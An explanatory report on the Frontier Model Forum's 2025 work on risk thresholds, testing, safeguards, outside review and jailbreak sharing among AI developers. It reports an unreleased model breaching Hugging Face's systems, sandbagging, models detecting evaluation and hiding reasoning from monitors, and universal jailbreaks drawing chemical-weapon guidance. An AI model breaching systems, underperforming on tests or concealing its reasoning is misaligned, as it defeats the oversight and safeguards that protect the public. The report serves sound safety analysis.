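# The Frontier Model Forum in 2025: Technical Reports, Information Sharing and US Deregulation

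## The Forum, its members and the thresholds in their safety frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit organisation that works on the most severe risks of the most advanced AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced its founding on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the dates in the Forum's *Publications*. These six member firms fund and govern the Forum. In 2025 the Forum published four technical reports on how the firms manage severe risks, and the firms signed an agreement to share information about threats. In the same year the second Trump administration turned federal AI policy towards deregulation.

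The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three mandates for the organisation, which are to identify best practices and support standards for the safety and security of frontier AI, to advance the science behind them, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. The board has one member from each member firm, and most of them work in policy or public affairs. They include Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer.

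The Forum is small compared with the companies behind it. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. It also manages the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the four founding firms and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023 to pay for outside research. The fund awarded $4 million to twelve recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to eleven in its second, in November 2025.

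### Frontier AI frameworks and the four reports

Most of the Forum's 2025 publications concern frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published policies for finding, measuring and limiting the most severe risks of their most advanced models. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that four more companies had made the same promise by December 2025. By then, twelve companies had published frameworks, including all six member firms. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, but California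 and the European Union have since written similar requirements into their rules.

When the Frontier Model Forum introduced its report series in April 2025, it described the usual parts of a safety framework. A developer identifies severe risks, sets thresholds for them, tests its models against those thresholds, adds mitigations (safeguards on the model or the system around it), and makes named people responsible for the process. The Forum's brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (7 February 2025) explains that developers define thresholds in advance so that everyone knows which results call for a deeper look or heightened safeguards. It also acknowledges that setting thresholds is hard while the technology is changing quickly and understanding of its risks is still at an early stage.

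The four technical reports of 2025 take up these parts in turn:

- *Frontier Capability Assessments* (22 April), on testing models for dangerous abilities
- Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) (18 June), on which risks to cover and where to set the limits
- *Frontier Mitigations* (30 June), on safeguards
- *Third-Party Assessments* (4 August), on review by outsiders

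The Forum's technical reports survey member firms' practices and set no binding standard. The Forum meant them to inform others about current practice and support later work on standards. Because the Forum answers to the companies it describes, the reports are good evidence of what those firms consider normal but weaker evidence of how well their practices work.

### Which risks belong in a framework

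A large AI company manages many risks that its frontier AI framework does not cover. In its June report, the Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for the extra layer of control a framework provides.

1. **Marginal risk.** The model must add something to what people can already do with existing tools. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find does not qualify. One that lets unskilled people build a chemical weapon, which once took the resources of a state, does.
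2. **Severity and scale.** The harm must reach many people or cause economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Developers share no exact figure. For comparison, the Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which counts an event as catastrophic above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds of damage.
3. **Credibility.** There must be a believable path from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
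4. **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could come at once, or nobody could undo it, so developers cannot count on reacting in time.

These are guides to judgement, and the Forum acknowledges that developers have little data for applying them. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of valves and pumps, but AI developers have no such history to use. Their estimates are mostly qualitative, and any numbers they give often come from asking experts.

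Developers use threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity and national security, to find the risks. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask which steps a model could make easier. They may also start from what a model can do and work forward to possible misuse. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches. The result should be a list of specific tasks that an attacker would need help with, which testers can then try on the model.

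Based on this work, the Forum sees agreement emerging on three domains. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, where a model could give people with few resources access to weapons of mass destruction. The second is advanced cyber threats, which include attacks on critical infrastructure that would otherwise require rare expertise. The third is advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes models that act against human intentions and models that speed up AI research so much that other safeguards cannot keep up.

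The members agree less on autonomy than on weapons and hacking. The Forum claims only that every member firm covers at least two of its three domains. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI's adds AI self-improvement, and Google's adds misalignment, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is outside the Forum's three domains.

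### From a dangerous ability to a decision about release

For each risk in scope, a framework typically has two thresholds. The enabling capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model could make extreme harm possible if the developer released it without further safeguards. The acceptable deployment threshold is the test that such a model must meet, with safeguards in place, before the developer releases it or trains it further. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure.

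OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, gives a biological example of an enabling capability threshold. The threat is that a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, uses a model to make a known biological weapon. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives the novice meaningful help beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide.

If tests show that a new model has reached the "High" level, OpenAI may release it only after adding safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and deciding that they reduce the risk enough. This decision applies the acceptable deployment threshold. According to the Forum, developers weigh the model's ability, the likely effectiveness of the safeguards and the resilience of society. OpenAI has a further level, "Critical", for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent,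 or that could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

In the Forum's view, this sequence lets developers prepare for risks that do not exist yet without adopting heavy safeguards too early, and it gives them a fixed point at which to add those safeguards. The enabling capability threshold gives testers something fairly concrete to look for. The acceptable deployment threshold is much vaguer, and two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model passes. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

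The frameworks differ in their details even for biology, where the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold. Anthropic's 2025 threshold covered a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a CBRN weapon. Google's threshold covers the added harm that groups with low to medium resources could do, compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's baseline is 2021. Each definition needs a baseline, and the member firms do not agree on how to choose one.

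### Fixed and moving baselines

A developer can fix its baseline at a date, say 2023, and judge every later model against the world as it was then. This standard is clear and doesn't change, but it may put a careful firm at a disadvantage if a rival has already released a model with the same dangerous ability and weak safeguards. The careful firm would have to hold its own model back, even though anyone who wants that ability could get it from the rival. The Forum doubts that firms could sustain such a standard without industry-wide or international rules. It adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

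The alternative is to judge only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including other models. This approach adapts as circumstances change, but it can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose, for illustration, that a developer may release a model only if it raises the chance of a catastrophic attack by less than 5% over the current level, and that five developers in turn release models that each add 4%. All five models pass because each developer compares its model with a world that already contains the earlier ones. Together they raise the risk by about 22% (1.04⁵ ≈ 1.217), more than four times the limit. With a baseline fixed at the start, the second release would have failed because it brings the total increase to about 8%.

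A single reckless developer can do the same damage faster. If it releases a model that adds 30%, every other developer's baseline immediately rises by the same amount.

The June report sets out how each member firm's framework handled the problem at the time:

| Member firm | Baseline or comparison | What happens if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Takes marginal risk into account when setting safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival has verifiably released a similar system without comparable ones. It must confirm that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
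| Anthropic | Fixed 2023 baseline for risk before mitigations | Anthropic may reconsider required safeguards if a rival passes, or will soon pass, a threshold without equivalent ones. It must stay more cautious than the rival and argue for regulation |
| Google | Other widely available models, when it adjusts security levels | Google's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
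| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including models that anyone can download | No separate clause, but rivals' downloadable models raise the baseline |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models; only "net new" outcomes count | No separate clause, but rivals' models raise the baseline |
| Amazon | Other public research and existing tools | No separate clause, but new public tools raise the baseline |

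The clauses that let a firm relax its safeguards if its rivals do have drawn the most attention. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it was published in April 2025. The clause's conditions are real constraints, especially the duty to disclose any adjustment publicly, but they are weaker than they look. OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, which means little if the rival has almost no protection. It also promises that each adjustment will not meaningfully raise the overall risk, but this tests only the risk that each adjustment adds, so a series of small adjustments could add up just as the five models did.

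OpenAI and Anthropic measure dangerous ability against a fixed baseline year, so a rival's release can change the safeguards they apply but not whether their own model counts as dangerous. Under the comparisons that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon use, a rival's release can affect that classification, because once a similar ability is widely available, a new model with that ability may add too little to cross the enabling capability threshold. The clauses, as the Forum describes them, would not oblige the firm to announce that this had happened.

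The Forum did not resolve the dispute. It suggested that developers might commit to safeguards at least as strict as those common in the industry at the time, and share enough information about them, publicly or privately, for others to do the same. This would keep a firm's safeguards from being weaker than those of its peers, but safeguards could still weaken across the whole industry.

### What has happened to the clauses since

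Anthropic has changed its position most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force in June 2025, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this had meant, since the first version, that the company would pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place in time. Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

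The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Extending the argument against fixed baselines, Anthropic reasons that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

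An appendix still commits Anthropic to delaying models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. It must hold such a model back as needed, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety. Under the 2025 arrangement, Anthropic had to pause unless careless rivals gave it a reason to reconsider. The company has kept part of its fixed baseline and still compares a model with the best ones of 2023 when assessing help with novel chemical and biological weapons.

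Anthropic gave up the commitment because it feared that careless developers would overtake a responsible one that paused. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". One executive said that unilateral promises made no sense while competitors were racing ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely regarded the change as a broken commitment. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this gives outsiders nothing to hold the company to.

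Google has revised its framework twice since the June report, in September 2025 and April 2026. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds a set of "tracked" capability levels in some domains. It seems to keep some form of the earlier condition about the rest of the industry. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors company policies, Google believes its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*). An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but found that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

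OpenAI's clause on rivals is in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which has a section on marginal risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal compliance and called the framework the foundation of its approach. By August, parts of the framework were out of date. One of the company's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it also paused some training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.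 In late September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

METR's December 2025 comparison shows that Meta still set its thresholds by what a model would "uniquely enable", as it had in June.

By November 2026 OpenAI was calling for the shared standard that the Forum had reported missing. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on development that all frontier developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in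 Control*.

Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any common limit than OpenAI's. Models read text in small pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token.

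## How the reports say models should be tested, safeguarded and reviewed

Three of the Forum's 2025 reports cover how models should be tested, safeguarded and reviewed. They apply, for example, when a developer wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

The developer begins with a frontier capability assessment, a set of tests and analysis used to determine whether the model has reached an enabling capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common types. They differ mainly in how closely they resemble a real attack, and the more realistic ones cost more.

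A relative capability assessment compares the new model with one the developer has already tested. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) than a model that was safe enough to release, the developer infers that the new one is safe enough too. A similar score is also acceptable if the new model will have the same safeguards that made the older one safe. These tests are mostly automated and take days. They often suffice for models behind the frontier and for small updates.

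The main weakness is that benchmarks are only indirectly connected to real harm. A model may answer questions about pathogens well, but an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory. Comparing a new model with an earlier one also carries over any mistake made in deciding to release the earlier one. Small gains could add up over several models, so some developers decide in advance how large an improvement, or how much time since the last full assessment, will trigger a fuller one.

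A bottleneck assessment starts from the obstacles that keep people from making biological weapons today. Experts identify an obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, and testers check whether the model removes it. The Virology Capabilities Test, a relevant benchmark, has 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research and includes photographs and microscope images. The Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* says the Forum supported the test's development through the AI Safety Fund.

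If a novice using the model still performs well below an expert, the obstacle probably remains. For a model close to a threshold, the assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the findings need investigation. The main weakness of this method is that the experts may pick the wrong obstacle, in which case a model that scores poorly could still help an attacker in some other way.

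Developers often run these tests on a version of the model with fewer refusals. Refusals lower the score on a test of dangerous knowledge even when the model could answer the questions, and determined users can often get around them. Testers also give the model useful tools and careful prompts, and leave a margin for better techniques that people may discover after release.

A threat simulation assessment rehearses a large part of an attack with harmless substitutes. Testers might ask some novices to carry out a sequence of laboratory steps with the model and others to do so with only the internet, then compare their success. If the model makes little difference, the developer has evidence of low risk that doesn't depend on having guessed the right bottleneck. The Forum gives no timeline for these assessments, but calls them extremely resource-intensive and suggests that they may be best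 for occasionally measuring the risk from AI models in general, instead of testing every new release.

Even a simulation is only partly realistic, because the organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone. A result of "no difference" may just mean that the study had too few participants to detect one.

Most developers separate the people who run the tests from those who build the model, and a named decision-maker accepts whatever risk remains. But the April report does not give detailed guidance on when an ability becomes worrying enough to require safeguards, so each company still has to decide which test results call for them.

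### A trial of novices in the laboratory

The largest public study of this kind shows how hard that decision can be. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, attended a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, with materials chosen for safety, on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence.

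Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with the internet. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

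Other results tended to favour the AI group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

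The Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff from all six member firms helped with its design and operations. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their plan beforehand and assessed the results without knowing who had used AI. These precautions make it harder for a sponsor to shape the findings.

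Results from computer-based tests are more alarming. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Practical skill, which written answers can't supply, probably explains much of the gap between these results and the laboratory results. But Hong and colleagues also suspect that their participants, who had four hours of training in using AI, did not use the models as effectively as they could have.

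Nobody has settled whether a 1.4-fold improvement would count as "meaningful" help under a threshold like OpenAI's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 fell well short of a fivefold improvement for novices. It provides little evidence about experts or the models of late 2026.

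### Safeguards and their limits

A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) sorts these into five families and admits limits to all of them:

| Family | Example for biological weapons | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting capability | Filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to remove the knowledge later | The same knowledge helps vaccine research. A model may also work out the missing knowledge, or a user may supply it |
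| Training behaviour | Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | The underlying ability remains, and clever prompts or further training can bring it out. Overcautious models also refuse ordinary medical questions |
| Detecting and intervening | Scan questions and answers, then block a reply, end the session or alert a human reviewer | Monitoring adds cost and delay, and stricter monitors block more harmless requests |
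| Controlling access | Give less restricted versions only to verified researchers, or release the model in stages | Checks can burden legitimate researchers and intrude on privacy |
| Supporting outside defences | Help others to screen DNA orders or watch for pathogens in wastewater, and share information on threats | Developers often do not run these defences, and too much shared detail could help an attacker |

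Developers rely more on safeguards that act after training, which they find easier to implement and assess, than on removing knowledge. Automated monitors are one such safeguard, and they involve a trade-off between cost and accuracy. The easiest to set up is a second language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful, but it is expensive to run on every conversation. A classifier trained for the purpose costs less to run and can stop an answer partway through, but takes longer to build. A linear probe, which looks for warning patterns in the numbers the model computes internally as it produces an answer, is cheaper still. Developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new model, and it may miss cases unlike those in its training data.

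Because every safeguard has gaps, developers use several at once. Suppose a model's refusals and a separate monitor each stop 90% of dangerous requests. Only 1% of those requests get past both if their failures are unrelated, but as many as 10% could if the same disguise works against both.

The Forum describes testing safeguards both individually and together. Testing a monitor alone shows how many dangerous requests it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks, which makes a fault easier to locate. Testing the whole system shows how the parts interact. Internal teams know the system best but may share its designers' blind spots, so developers also hire specialist firms and pay outsiders who report flaws. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have. Developers need to keep monitoring the system after release because attackers find new methods.

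Some developers have begun to use these results to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. They combine data on how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards with experts' estimates of how many attackers exist and how hard they would try. The experts' estimates are mostly judgement. Anthropic has published a report explaining why it considered the risk remaining with its Claude 4 safeguards low enough for release, so outsiders can at least examine the reasoning.

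Later testing suggests that safeguards have improved but are still not dependable. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the institute's testers needed several hours to find a general way around a newer model's safety rules, up from minutes for an earlier generation. This was roughly a 40-fold increase, but the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

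### Review by outsiders

The developer may also want someone else to check its conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three functions for outside reviewers.

Confirmation means checking the developer's work. Reviewers might repeat a biology test on which the model fell just short of a threshold, or ask whether the test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. They may also examine how the developer reasoned from the results to a decision to release the model.

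To make testing more robust, outside assessors use their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. This can uncover risks that the developer did not think to test for. METR, for example, tests whether models can do AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own aims.

In supplementation, a developer brings in experts or extra staff to help with its own tests. For example, a biosecurity specialist might help design them. This can improve the tests considerably but provides little independent scrutiny.

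The Forum supports outside assessment "where appropriate", a qualifier it repeats in various forms throughout the report. It says outside assessments complement internal safety processes and do not replace them. The developer decides when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. The report even allows sufficiently independent employees to do some of the open-ended work it discusses under third-party assessment.

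Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. This is broader than model testing, and the Forum's report explicitly excludes wider auditing from its scope. The authors include people at METR and Apollo Research, which already assess models and could expect more work if auditing spread.

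The best argument for giving auditors deep access comes from limits the Forum acknowledges. Documents show how a safeguard should work but may not show how it performs under stress. A reviewer may need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules to repeat a test properly. Yet the Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. A company that controls the information can leave reviewers unable to find its mistakes, even if it acts honestly.

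The Forum's most serious reason for restraint is security, since an assessor who holds a model that rarely refuses requests becomes a target for thieves. Its other reasons are that thorough testing takes time and computing power, and that few people have both skill in testing AI and deep knowledge of weapons or hacking. Different assessors' results are also hard to compare without common standards.

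These are good reasons to choose assessors carefully and give them secure places to work, but weaker reasons to let the company decide whether anyone checks its work. Developers also have some control over the shortage, because assessment organisations need money and access to grow. The Forum itself calls for sustainable funding and clearer rules on access.

### What the 2026 cyber report added

Many of the benchmarks that seemed hard in 2025 are now largely solved, so they no longer distinguish between strong models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) acknowledges this problem and adds that models may have seen the answers during training. Even elaborate exercises in simulated computer networks may be unrealistic, because nobody is defending the network.

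The report is the first in the series to apply the general method to one kind of risk. It finds that member firms' thresholds centre on two dangers: a model that significantly helps unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can complete an attack from start to finish by itself. The details vary. Amazon's threshold refers to a moderately skilled attacker, while one of Meta's describes an outcome, the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network.

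The Forum says no single test is likely to show whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. It says developers should weigh several kinds of evidence together, but it is unclear which combination is enough. The frameworks generally set no thresholds for help to highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. Tests of safeguards may stay useful for longer than tests of ability, because a model that answers every question on an ability test correctly can still have safeguards that fail.

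The February report mostly discusses safeguards against people who misuse a model. Refusing dangerous requests from customers or checking their identities would not have been enough to stop the unreleased OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face later in 2026. The April 2025 report had warned that a model's autonomous abilities could be dangerous before its release, and the June report recommended sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated environment. The advice was sound, but the breach showed that developers could not rely on containment during testing.

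### Models that recognise tests or conceal their reasoning

All these assessments rely on a model behaving in a test much as it would elsewhere. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In April 2025, the Forum considered the risk of models doing this of their own accord not yet significant. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view that December. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the institute found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but found no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously.

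A model's good test results are harder to trust when it detects that it is being tested, even if it doesn't cheat. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

One defence is to read the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) calls this valuable but fragile. It recommends that developers publish tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning and generally avoid training the reasoning to look nice, since that could teach a model to hide its intentions. It also recommends that they favour designs in which the model has to write out its reasoning to solve long problems, at least until other methods offer similar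 insight. The brief says other considerations may override these recommendations.

Developers have followed some of this advice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that most leading reasoning models could be monitored fairly easily, but not perfectly, and that reading their reasoning worked far better than watching only their actions and answers. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose with four proposed indicators and found that none of the companies covered all four.

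AI systems have since become harder to monitor. In 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examined how oversight could deteriorate, drawing partly on 25 interviews with experts. In December the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. It concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. This weakens the approach of the 2025 reports, which treated analysis of a model's reasoning as a check for sandbagging and as a promising way to detect harmful intent after release.

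## How member firms share information on threats and vulnerabilities

When a company finds a gap in its safeguards, its rivals may well have the same gap. Developers build and train their models in similar ways, so a jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, can work on more than one company's products. A universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe research in which one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques.

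Member firms have reasons to keep the vulnerabilities they find to themselves. Antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another, because firms that share information about their products and plans can use it to compete less. A detailed report may also reveal trade secrets, such as how a company's monitors work. Sharing a working jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons is also dangerous, since anyone who receives it could leak it.

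### The agreement of March 2025

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all six member firms had signed an agreement meant to get around these obstacles. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary arrangement, open at that stage only to members. The Forum had spent the previous year working out its scope and legal protections with the firms' experts and lawyers. It covers three categories of information:

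- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. A jailbreak is one example. Another is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to make the model misbehave.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A firm might pass on the internet addresses of hackers who tried to steal its model.
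- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A firm might warn the others that its newest model can carry out a cyberattack unaided, so that they test their own models for the same ability.

Warnings about capabilities are probably the hardest for a company to give, because they also tell rivals how far ahead it is.

Before the firms signed the agreement, the Forum tested information sharing on material they were publishing anyway, which carried little commercial risk. It arranged briefings on several jailbreaks that Anthropic had described and on OpenAI's threat reports, and helped to notify researchers at the other firms. OpenAI's reports name state-affiliated hackers and covert influence campaigns, give the number of accounts the company has banned, and describe tactics such as phishing, according to a July 2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute,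 a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The agreement extends this sharing to confidential information.

### From one firm's discovery to another's fix

The Frontier Model Forum does not list the agreement's text among its publications, so outsiders know the terms only from the Forum's descriptions. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from 12 May 2026, is the fullest of these. A tester at Microsoft might, for example, find a jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and suspect that it would also work on Google's models.

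| Step | What the Forum has described | What it has not made public |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft decides whether to share the jailbreak | It counts as a vulnerability, and sharing is voluntary | How firms choose what to share, and how often they hold something back |
| Microsoft sends a report | A secure, confidential system protects intellectual property and keeps the exchange within antitrust law | Whether anyone at the Forum checks reports first, and whether Microsoft can choose which members receive them |
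| Google receives it | The system connects the teams that build technical solutions to these risks | How long this takes, and whether Google must acknowledge the report |
| Google puts it to use | Google may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security | Who checks this, and what happens to a firm that breaks the rule |
| Google fixes the flaw | Shared information has led to improvements at member firms | Whether Google has any duty or deadline to act, and whether Microsoft learns the result |

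Under the listed purposes, Google could add the jailbreak to its safety tests, train a monitor to catch it, or generate similar examples and train its model to refuse them. It could not use Microsoft's report simply to make a better product. This restriction protects the firm that shares and should also make the exchange easier to defend under antitrust law. But some of the purposes are broad. "Safety research" includes work that enables independent evaluations of a model's capabilities as well as its safety, and such results are useful to a competitor.

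### What the firms have exchanged

On 16 February 2026, almost a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also developed guidance through it on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The guidance covers how models should answer such prompts in biology and cybersecurity, and comes with datasets for testing them.

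Besides passing on warnings, member firms can test their models on the same difficult questions, which can help them agree more closely on where a helpful answer becomes a dangerous one. A user refused by one company's model would then be less likely to get the answer from another's.

The update contains no figures, such as the number of reports or how long firms took to respond, and no example of a flaw that one member fixed because another had reported it. The Forum also did not disclose whether all six firms contribute reports or some mostly receive them. In May it wrote that sharing had produced "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but again it did not name any. The claim is plausible, because a company that receives working jailbreaks can test its models against them immediately, but it does not show how much the firms share.

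In February the Forum also said it intended to try voluntary sharing with outside organisations, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on this and was exploring exchanges with governments. By September 2026 it had listed no announcement of a new participant.

The gap matters because attackers can choose the weakest model. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is not a Forum member, along with evidence that xAI's model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Joining the agreement would not guarantee a better response, but such a report would at least reach people responsible for handling it.

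### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May brief, the Forum argues that people confuse three activities. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of knowledge, usually in several directions, to prevent future harm. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that a particular event has occurred, and the law usually requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it, which is mainly the responsibility of the affected company.

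The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting because it fears that a badly designed reporting law would stop firms from sharing. If telling a rival about a near miss created a duty to tell a regulator, companies would have a reason not to tell anyone. The Forum therefore recommends narrow legal definitions of an incident, with voluntary channels for less serious events and early warnings. At a workshop held by the US standards agency NIST two days later, the Forum said in its slides that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

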